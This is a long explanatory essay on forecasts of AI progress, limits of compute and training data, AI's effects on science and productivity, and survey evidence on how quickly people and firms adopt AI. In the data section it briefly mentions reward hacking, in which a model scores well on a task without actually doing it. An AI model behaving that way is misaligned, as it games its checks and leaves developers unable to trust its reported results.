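**Data.** Under the usual rule for pretraining, a company enlarges the model and its training text by the same factor, so the text grows with the square root of compute. Four more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by 625 and the text by 25. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that companies would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. They can make it last longer by training on the same text several times or on text that models have written, and there is no sign yet that the stock has run out. Radar Digital reports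 METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Capabilities have not accelerated nearly as much, and researchers do not agree on why.

Reinforcement learning needs different data, namely tasks whose results can be scored reliably. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) asked how slowly companies would produce more of these tasks, and whether "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing the task, would slow this further. Such tasks are cheap to produce in programming, but a task that takes a person three months and needs an expert to grade it is expensive. Future models will need many tasks of that kind to improve at longer work.

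Some methods show their full benefit only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A company without enough chips for large runs might never discover how good the design is, so part of what looks like better algorithms is really a benefit of more compute. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. Companies have not published the data that would settle this.

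### What slower growth in compute would do

Experiments need chips, so slower growth in compute also slows the search for better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and concluded that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. Their model assumes that AI cannot keep accelerating its own progress through software alone.

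The table compares this with a case in which better methods arrive at the same rate regardless. It assumes that the time horizon now doubles every four months, that effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and that the relationship between the two stays the same.

| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Longer after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5-fold, efficiency 6-fold | 30-fold | 4 months | 4,096 times |
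| Compute slows to 2.5-fold, efficiency unaffected | 15-fold | 5 months | about 750 times |
| Compute slows to 2.5-fold, efficiency slows in proportion | 7-fold | 7 months | about 115 times |
| Compute stops growing, efficiency unaffected | 6-fold | 7.6 months | about 80 times |

With a proportional slowdown, the doubling time would return to METR's long-run figure of seven months. That would end the acceleration, but a 12-hour horizon, like that of Claude Opus 4.6, would still grow to about eight months of full-time work in four years. Under the proportional model, horizons would eventually stop growing if compute stopped growing altogether.

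It already looks doubtful that AI progress is strictly proportional to growth in compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that compute grew three- to fourfold a year both before and during the faster growth in time horizons of 2024 and 2025. According to the post, companies got the extra progress "essentially for free" through reinforcement learning. If progress can speed up without faster growth in compute, it may also slow by less than compute growth does.

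### The case for a slowdown

Much of the progress since 2024 has come from increases that companies can make only once. The leading developers cannot use more chips than the world has, a training run cannot usefully last for years, and investment cannot grow much faster than the economy forever. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Suppose a company spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and raises that amount tenfold each year. After two years, its reinforcement learning compute has grown a hundredfold, while its total compute has at most doubled. By then reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, and from that point it can grow no faster than the company's whole compute budget.

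On current trends, several of these increases would run out at about the same time, between 2027 and 2029. Progress would then have to come from better methods, just as the chips for testing them became scarce. The recent jump may also overstate the underlying pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Anthropic's models had previously lagged on the ECI, so the company may only have caught up. It may also have brought progress forward with one unusually large increase in training compute, since Claude Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor. This is compatible with Kaplan's statement that *most* Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations.

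This argument is strong enough that the current pace should not be the default assumption for 2030. Its one serious weakness is that the limits it describes mostly take effect from 2028 on, and AI could be doing a large share of AI research by then. Redwood Research asked in 2025 whether progress would slow once reinforcement learning had caught up with the available compute, but the ECI record was still rising at its faster rate in June 2026. The best early evidence of a slowdown would be a year in which the leading companies' compute grew less than threefold and their models' scores also rose more slowly. If only compute growth slowed, better methods would be making up for it.

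### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their median answer was 2060. A year later it was 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour had moved from 2164 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, notes that the wording of the question alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can check the forecasts against outcomes yet, but the 13-year revision is a reason to doubt them, because people who have already weighed the evidence properly should be about as likely to move their forecasts later as earlier. The 69-year gap between the two 2023 dates is also hard to explain by slow adoption alone.

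In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The institute then worked with METR on a small survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025). Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Assuming that AI could beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the experts put the chance at 20.5% and the superforecasters at 18%.

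If effective compute grew 15-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, tripling the pace would require growth of 15³, or 3,375-fold, a year. Chips might supply a factor of five, so better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 675. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes 8% look low, but the question is still open because the finding covers only one company and less than two years.

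Sceptics who expected a plateau have a poor record so far. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that AI had shown no inflection point and was suffering from diminishing returns, since yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 despite far higher spending. But by then MMLU scores were nearly at their maximum, which left little room for gains. The paper also calculated its line for "observed" progress by putting growth in compute into a known scaling law, so the line could not have shown any acceleration from better methods. *METR Time Horizons* was more tentative. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which could still prove right over the next year.

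Forecasters who expected fast progress have also underestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later moved to slower forecasts. At the start of 2026 he put even odds on an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, by late 2029. In April he moved the date to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November the group calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Three months before, the chance of that had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a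 speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, thezvi reports.

Most of the errors are in the same direction, but several concern the same uncertain measurement, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. At the low end of METR's range, AI's own contribution to the speed-up would be a factor of about 1.2, and Greenblatt would have been right.

Forecasts about practical work have more often been too optimistic. Naam found that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the length of the tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's expectation of something like AGI by early 2027 also looks doubtful. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this expectation would be proven wrong by mid-2027, but that AI would by then succeed more often than not at research engineering tasks that take a full working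 day. OpenAI's agents still failed at most tasks of about that length in October 2026, so even this more cautious forecast will come true only if they improve rapidly over the next few months.

### Forecasts for the rest of the decade

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They consider AI to have reached this level when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. They put the chance that an AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

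The group reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report gives mid-2028. The group also ran its full model many times, and the runs that matched METR's estimate had a median date of February 2027.

That last result deserves the least trust. The model gave what happened less than a 4% chance, so the few runs that match it may do so for the wrong reasons, and they will tend to have the most extreme assumptions. The group has not settled on why its model failed. The simpler methods avoid this problem but extrapolate from short trends, and one relies on staff's judgements of their own productivity. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon, if any,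 would amount to full automation of coding. The November forecasts avoid some of that difficulty, but the forecasters say that METR's heavily redacted report influenced them more than any other evidence.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction by different amounts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Broader groups give later dates. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on compute had central estimates in the 2030s for AI that does most valuable work. Those estimates predate most of this year's evidence, and the large survey that gave 2047 is from 2023.

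The OECD sets out scenarios for 2030 instead of choosing a date. They are a stall, slower progress, steady progress and acceleration. A complete stall is the least plausible, because compute and better methods would both have to stop producing gains within four years, and neither shows signs of that now. Which of the others happens depends on whether AI takes over most AI research before funding for chips stops multiplying, which will probably be around 2028.

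## Whether better AI speeds up science and the economy

AI has sped up mathematics and programming, but economists have so far found little effect on the productivity of whole countries. How soon and how cheaply people get proofs, medicines or goods depends both on what AI can do and on every step it does not do. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 1% of a company's costs, an AI that does the books for free saves the company 1%, and a model ten times as capable saves no more unless it also takes over other work.

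### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a hundred years of technological progress within a decade. If the century after 1925 had run ten times as fast, people would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the bombing of Hiroshima would have come about three months after the Manhattan Project began.

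The argument is that human research effort grows about 4% a year, while the total amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. This difference has little effect while AI does little of the research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort grows at close to AI's rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse relate research effort to technological progress with the equation that Cunningham and colleagues apply to algorithms, g = δ·R^λ·A^(−β), but use A for technology in the whole economy. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Progress is steady when R^λ grows as fast as A^β, so its rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. With research effort growing 4% a year, technology advances by 0.75 × 4%/2.4, or 1.25% a year.

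Making a century of progress in a decade means progressing ten times as fast. If progress scales with research effort to the power of 0.75, effort first has to jump 21.5-fold. It then has to grow 40% a year, or another 29-fold over the decade, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The total increase is about 620-fold, or nearly a doubling every year. In a conservative scenario where training runs have stopped getting bigger, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, which would bring more than 300 years of progress in ten.

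The decade in question begins only when AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to reach that point within twenty years and thought it could do so well within ten. The decade has not begun, since in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

The equation also assumes that research is all thinking, but much of it is waiting for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore consider a version in which the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, and they admit that "the case no longer seems clear", especially as this version ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Even the 19.6% figure overstates growth over the decade, because effort reaches that level only at the end.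 If effort grows fivefold each year, growth averages 10.6% and the decade brings about 70 years of progress, which would still be extraordinary.

They also argue that slow fields need not hold back fast ones, since overall progress is an average. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. The arithmetic is correct, but few people would call it a century of progress if it brought no new medicines. It matters more whether advances in the fast fields are of much use without advances in the slow ones.

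### If AI could replace any worker

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. Today a country can use its savings to build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. AI that could do any worker's job would remove this limit, because countries would spend some of their output on more AI workers, who would produce more output.

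One of their models needs no new technology at all. The economy spends its savings on AI workers and ordinary machines, and it grows more than 30% a year if

c ≤ 150,000·s^(10/7)

where c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that the economy saves. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on the price of chips and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. The economy would then have to save 20% of its output, which Western countries have done in the past. If an AI worker cost three times as much, the economy would have to save 43%.

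Research strengthens the effect because more workers also find more ideas. But the result depends on AI that can replace people in most or all tasks, including physical ones, and the models do not predict when that will exist. Erdil and Besiroglu thought widespread automation followed by explosive growth was about as likely as not by the end of this century. They considered nine objections and took several seriously, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, but found none decisive.

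### The work that AI cannot do

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the opposite case in 2018, in which some essential tasks are hard to automate. Such tasks can keep growth low even when automation is nearly complete, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of the model. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago.

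The table shows an extreme example. An economy produces computer work and care work, and people want them in fixed proportions. AI doubles the productivity of computer work every year, while the productivity of care work never improves.

| Year | Output | Growth over the past year | Share of labour in care work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.67 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
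| 3 | 3.33 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 4.44 | 11% | 89% |
| 6 | 4.71 | 6% | 94% |

AI improves at the same exponential rate throughout, but growth falls from 67% to 6%, and output can never exceed five times its starting level. Slow steps limit AI research in the same way. Real economies are less rigid, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheap, and AI may eventually learn to do the care work too. Aghion and his co-authors also found that AI that can automate research could raise growth permanently and, under certain conditions, without limit.

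Jack Clark spoke of a "compounding exponential" in 2023, but he expects bottlenecks to limit how much AI speeds up the economy. His forecast of 3–5% growth a year would be fast for a rich country but far from explosive. He told Conversations with Tyler in March 2025 that whenever his baby bumped its head, he asked Claude for reassurance while phoning the advice nurse. He could not give Claude's assessment to his healthcare provider, which needed a person to decide whether the child should have a prescription, so a better model would not have shortened the call. Clark expects trades such as gardening to change last, and thinks some large, established companies may resist AI more than governments do.

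### Acemoglu's calculation with newer numbers

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made a much lower estimate in 2024. He asked how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His method multiplies four numbers: the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, the share of those tasks on which using AI is profitable, the average saving on them, and labour's share of their value. His inputs give

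0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares this with two other sets of inputs. One comes from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), the other from Anton Korinek and four colleagues (2026), whose paper is on Anthropic's website. Korinek's group measures savings in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages, so its rows do not multiply out exactly.

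| Estimate | Tasks affected | Profitable share | Cost saving | Labour share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

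Three of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. His estimate that AI could affect 20% of work tasks is based on a 2023 assessment of language models, when the best could handle programming tasks that take people a few minutes. His estimate that 23% of those tasks would be profitable to automate comes from a study of computer vision, and the computing cost of a given AI capability has since fallen by at least two-thirds a year. His 27% saving in labour costs comes from experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants. Labour's share of costs, another input, has changed much less.

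Newer evidence on savings in software engineering comes from a study by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists, which Mukherjee describes in *The AI productivity boom has begun*. They examined how companies' share prices move with an index of AI stocks, and whether the effect was larger at companies that spend more on programmers. They excluded software companies and chip suppliers. They found that between November 2022 and December 2025, AI raised investors' valuation of software engineering by the same amount as a permanent 32.6% gain in productivity would have.

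A 32.6% productivity gain cuts the cost of the same work by 24.6%. This is an average over all software engineering at these companies, including tasks on which nobody uses AI, so it should be compared with 23% of Acemoglu's 27%, or 6.2%. The saving for software engineers is therefore about four times what he assumed for affected work in general. If the saving were as large for all affected work, his total would rise from 0.66% to 2.6%. If AI also affected 60% of GDP, as Aghion and Bunel assumed, the total would be 7.9%.

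Those totals are optimistic, because programming is among the work AI does best and share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may not be met. Acemoglu's figure is still probably several times too low, but an extra 2.6% over ten years is only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

Acemoglu's method also caps the possible gain, whatever the inputs. Even if AI did every task for free, the formula would give a one-time gain of 53.5%, labour's whole share. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that the calculation leaves out AI's effect on research, which could double productivity growth even without anything dramatic. Acemoglu's estimate differs from MacAskill and Moorhouse's mostly because he counts savings on work that people already do, while they count new technologies. Korinek's extreme scenario adds 2.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. With ordinary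 growth of about 2%, the total is roughly 4%, in the middle of Clark's range.

### GDP is up, but productivity shows little

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the second quarter's 2.2%, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. One strong quarter is little evidence of a trend, since growth also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and was 0.2% two quarters later. The government first estimated growth in the latest quarter at 3.4%, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the upward revision largely to revised data on software prices.

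AI contributes to these figures mainly through construction and equipment. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later puts it to good use. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate. The five largest spenders invested at least $115 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase equal to about 1.4% of GDP. Their effect on American growth was smaller because some of that money went abroad and GDP excludes imported chips. In Canada, which imports 75% of such equipment, economists at the Royal Bank of Canada found that AI investment had roughly no net effect on GDP, according to Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP*.

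Productivity is a better test of whether AI helps people once they have it. US output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). American productivity is therefore growing faster than in the 2010s, but no faster than its average since late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The later upward revision to GDP will probably add about a quarter of a point to the 2.1%, which would not change this comparison much. In Britain, output per hour grew 2.5% over the same year, down from 4.1% the year before, McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026*.

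Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity had been small so far. They thought the recent productivity pickup mostly reflected causes older than generative AI. They still expect large and lasting gains, because AI is spreading widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Most of their analysis dates from June.

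Productivity statistics are too rough to detect a small effect from AI. Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* reports that the American government revised its figure for second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. That revision is ten times as large as the yearly effect Acemoglu estimates. An effect as large as the one in Korinek's extreme scenario would be much easier to detect, and there is no sign of one yet.

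Official forecasts lie between those two. Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth* reports that the International Monetary Fund thinks AI could add up to 0.5 percentage points to yearly world growth, while the OECD expects 0.4 to 1.2 points of yearly productivity growth from it in member countries. A delay would not be unusual, since computers took many years to affect productivity, and most firms do not yet use AI intensively. The economist Joël Blit told Global News that the large gains come when companies redesign their business around a technology. Amazon, for example, rebuilt bookselling around the internet, while Barnes & Noble used it to track stock. This makes a later boom plausible but counts against the claim that new capabilities change the economy soon.

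### Where answers are cheap to check

Mathematics has changed much faster. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. When a globe turns, the line through its poles stays in place, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are transformations that respect addition and scaling and stretch nothing by more than a fixed factor. The question is whether every such operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a standard extension of ordinary space, maps some closed subspace other than the zero point and the whole space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026)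 reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

A week earlier, OpenAI had released an AI-written proof about multiplying matrices, the square tables of numbers that AI runs on. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width of the tables takes eight times as many steps. The proof shows that for very large tables the best possible factor is about 4.8, because the number of steps grows as the width to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected this exponent to be 2. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* that outside researchers re-proved the faster method, which OpenAI had published in October, and that the exponent has a formal version in Lean, a program that checks a proof line by line and rejects any step that does not follow. People therefore don't need to trust the AI, though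 they still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

Carollo and colleagues also cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. Companies announce the famous problems their models solve, so these examples are a selective sample. A theorem also may not be useful in practice. For example, a method with a better exponent can still be slower for tables of the size that computers handle. But several such results within a few months are strong evidence that AI has sped up at least this part of mathematics, which is where MacAskill and Moorhouse expected progress to speed up most.

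The cost of checking answers explains much of why AI speeds up some fields more than others. If an AI is right once in a hundred attempts and each check costs $1, finding a correct answer costs $100 on average. If each check is a laboratory study costing $1 million, finding a correct answer with the same AI costs $100 million.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what it did in one. AlphaFold could learn from structures that laboratories had already measured. But finding a protein's structure is only an early step towards developing a medicine. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover, then eight years to test in people and get approved. If AI made the discovery instantly, patients would wait eight years instead of twelve, so the process would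 be only 1.5 times as fast.

Regulators could save some of that time. During the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it must announce such meetings 15 days ahead. The larger delay comes from waiting to see whether patients get better or suffer side effects. AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, but each would still take as long to test.

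Robots may speed up research in fields that do not experiment on people. In the review *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) describes "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Jedlička also reports that publications related to AI in the natural sciences grew by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. This shows how widely scientists have taken up AI, but not necessarily that they are making more discoveries.

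Mathematics and theoretical computer science are speeding up first, along with the parts of programming and AI research that a computer can score, because they need no physical experiments and little is lost when an answer is wrong. Fields with good simulations, such as computational biology, are likely to follow, then chemistry and materials science as robots take on more of the laboratory work. Drug development will be among the last. Most of the economy resembles drug development more than mathematics, because results depend on equipment, customers and institutions that change at their own pace.

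## How quickly people and firms take up AI

The stages of diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, move at very different speeds. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a clause for the first time is a first-time user of AI, and one who drafts every contract with it is a regular user. The law firm has reorganised its work once it hires fewer juniors, checks drafts differently and charges by the contract instead of by the hour. First use of AI has spread faster than first use of the personal computer or the internet did. Far fewer people use AI every day at work, though their number is growing about as fast, and few firms seem to have reorganised their work so far.

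### One country, nine adoption rates

US surveys put AI adoption at between 10% and 78% for roughly the same months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of them: the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, and a survey of individuals. Bick, Blandin and Deming have run the survey of individuals every quarter since August 2024, and report on it in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). The table combines Allen's figures with the adult adoption rate from Bick and colleagues and an estimate from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or code, such as ChatGPT.

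| Who counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers at firms whose executives report using AI | 78% |
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 55% |
| Workers at firms whose executives report using language models | 54% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers who used it at work in the past week | 35% |
| Workers at firms that report AI use to the Census Bureau | 32% |
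| Firms that use AI in any part of the business | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work daily | 12% |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |

Counting workers instead of firms makes a large difference to the adoption rate because most firms are tiny. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. If they all used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% counted by firms and 56% counted by workers.

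Weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, still far below the executives' 78%. Most of that gap must therefore come from who answers and what they think is worth reporting, not from differences in who is counted, which Allen thought explained most of the spread. The 32% is also lower than the 41% of workers who say they use generative AI at work, which would be odd if firms reported everything their staff do. Some firms presumably don't know about this use, or don't mention it because it seems trivial.

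Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services"; it then widened the question to any business function. Reported use in manufacturing jumped from about 5% to 12%, largely because of the new wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) found that surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead, apparently because the main European survey asked about more uses, such as marketing.

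None of these figures measures how much of their work people do with AI. In the executive survey, 35% of respondents used it for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

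### How fast use is growing

Under the old Census question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, a rate that doubles it about every 16 months. Under the new question, the share was 18% at the end of 2025 and just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. At that rate it would take more than two years to double. The yearly gain rose from about four percentage points to about six, while the proportional growth rate fell. The change of question may explain part of this, but an S-curve also shows this pattern as it rises from zero, and proportional growth must eventually slow because the share cannot exceed 100%.

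Firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2025, slightly more than 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about that many were. In 2023, they had expected use to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. If firms had suddenly rushed to adopt AI, more of them would have been using it than had expected to.

The share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, with the fastest growth in the last quarter. The share using it daily grew at about the same rate, from 9% to 12%. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) notes that the longest time horizon METR had measured grew about fourfold over nearly the same period. The two growth rates are not directly comparable, because a time horizon, unlike a share of workers, has no upper limit. If the share of workers using generative AI keeps rising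 by ten points a year, it will reach 80% in about 2030, and the systems they use will have changed a great deal by then.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users worldwide in October 2025. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14% in the "Global South". Wealth does not explain everything, since there are also large gaps within Europe. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes a good part of the differences to the kinds of workers and firms a country has. It also finds that uptake is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI.

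### Steamships, motors and personal computers

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 when 166 countries began using 15 technologies from the past two centuries. On average, a country began using a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was much shorter for the computer and the internet than for the steamship. For ChatGPT it was close to zero, since people in most countries could use it the day it launched. But the lag ends when use begins, so it is a poor guide to how widely a technology then spreads. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies while falling further behind in how much they use them, a pattern that the Microsoft figures fit.

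Generative AI has also spread quickly within the United States, where 55% of adults used it three years after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, about 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its own in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. Price explains much of the difference. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already owned. At work, where employers usually paid for the computer, generative AI has spread about as fast as the personal computer did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*.

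Electricity is the classic case of a long wait between first use and large effects. Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not supply more than half until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David, whom *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, attributed the delay largely to old factories that still worked.

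Owners kept their steam-powered factories because they had already paid for them. In an invented example, running costs are $10 an item with steam and $7 with electricity, and a new building and machines add $5 an item in either case. Anyone starting from nothing chooses electricity, at $12 instead of $15. But the owner of an existing steam factory compares $10 with $12, and keeps using steam until the building wears out or the total cost of electric production falls below $10.

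Many factories that switched to electric power gained little at first. They replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big improvements came when each machine had its own small motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in bright single-storey buildings with no overhead shafts.

AI needs much less new equipment on the user's side, but a firm's procedures, contracts and trained staff can delay adoption as the old factory did. The numerical example also shows a limit of the comparison, because how long an owner waits depends on how fast the new technology improves, and electric motors did not double in capability every few months. The history supports expecting a delay, but we cannot use it to estimate how many decades the delay will last.

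### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, turned this history into a general argument in Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. The argument has four steps:

1. New methods, products, early use and reorganised work are separate stages, each with its own speed.
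2. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it.
3. The slowest stages depend on people, organisations and laws, so better AI cannot remove the delay.
4. Societies therefore have time to shape AI's effects with ordinary policy.

Narayanan's slides for a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, set out the stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
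|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps | Making a capable system reliable |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

Survey evidence strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress in AI and its adoption are separate stages. When about 40% of American adults used generative AI, it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, according to the slides. Capable systems also fail in practice. Prospect cites the pair's research showing that hospital systems for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often did poorly with real patients. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and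 Kapoor, 2025) points out that a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI counted the transcription of dictated notes as use. Only 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

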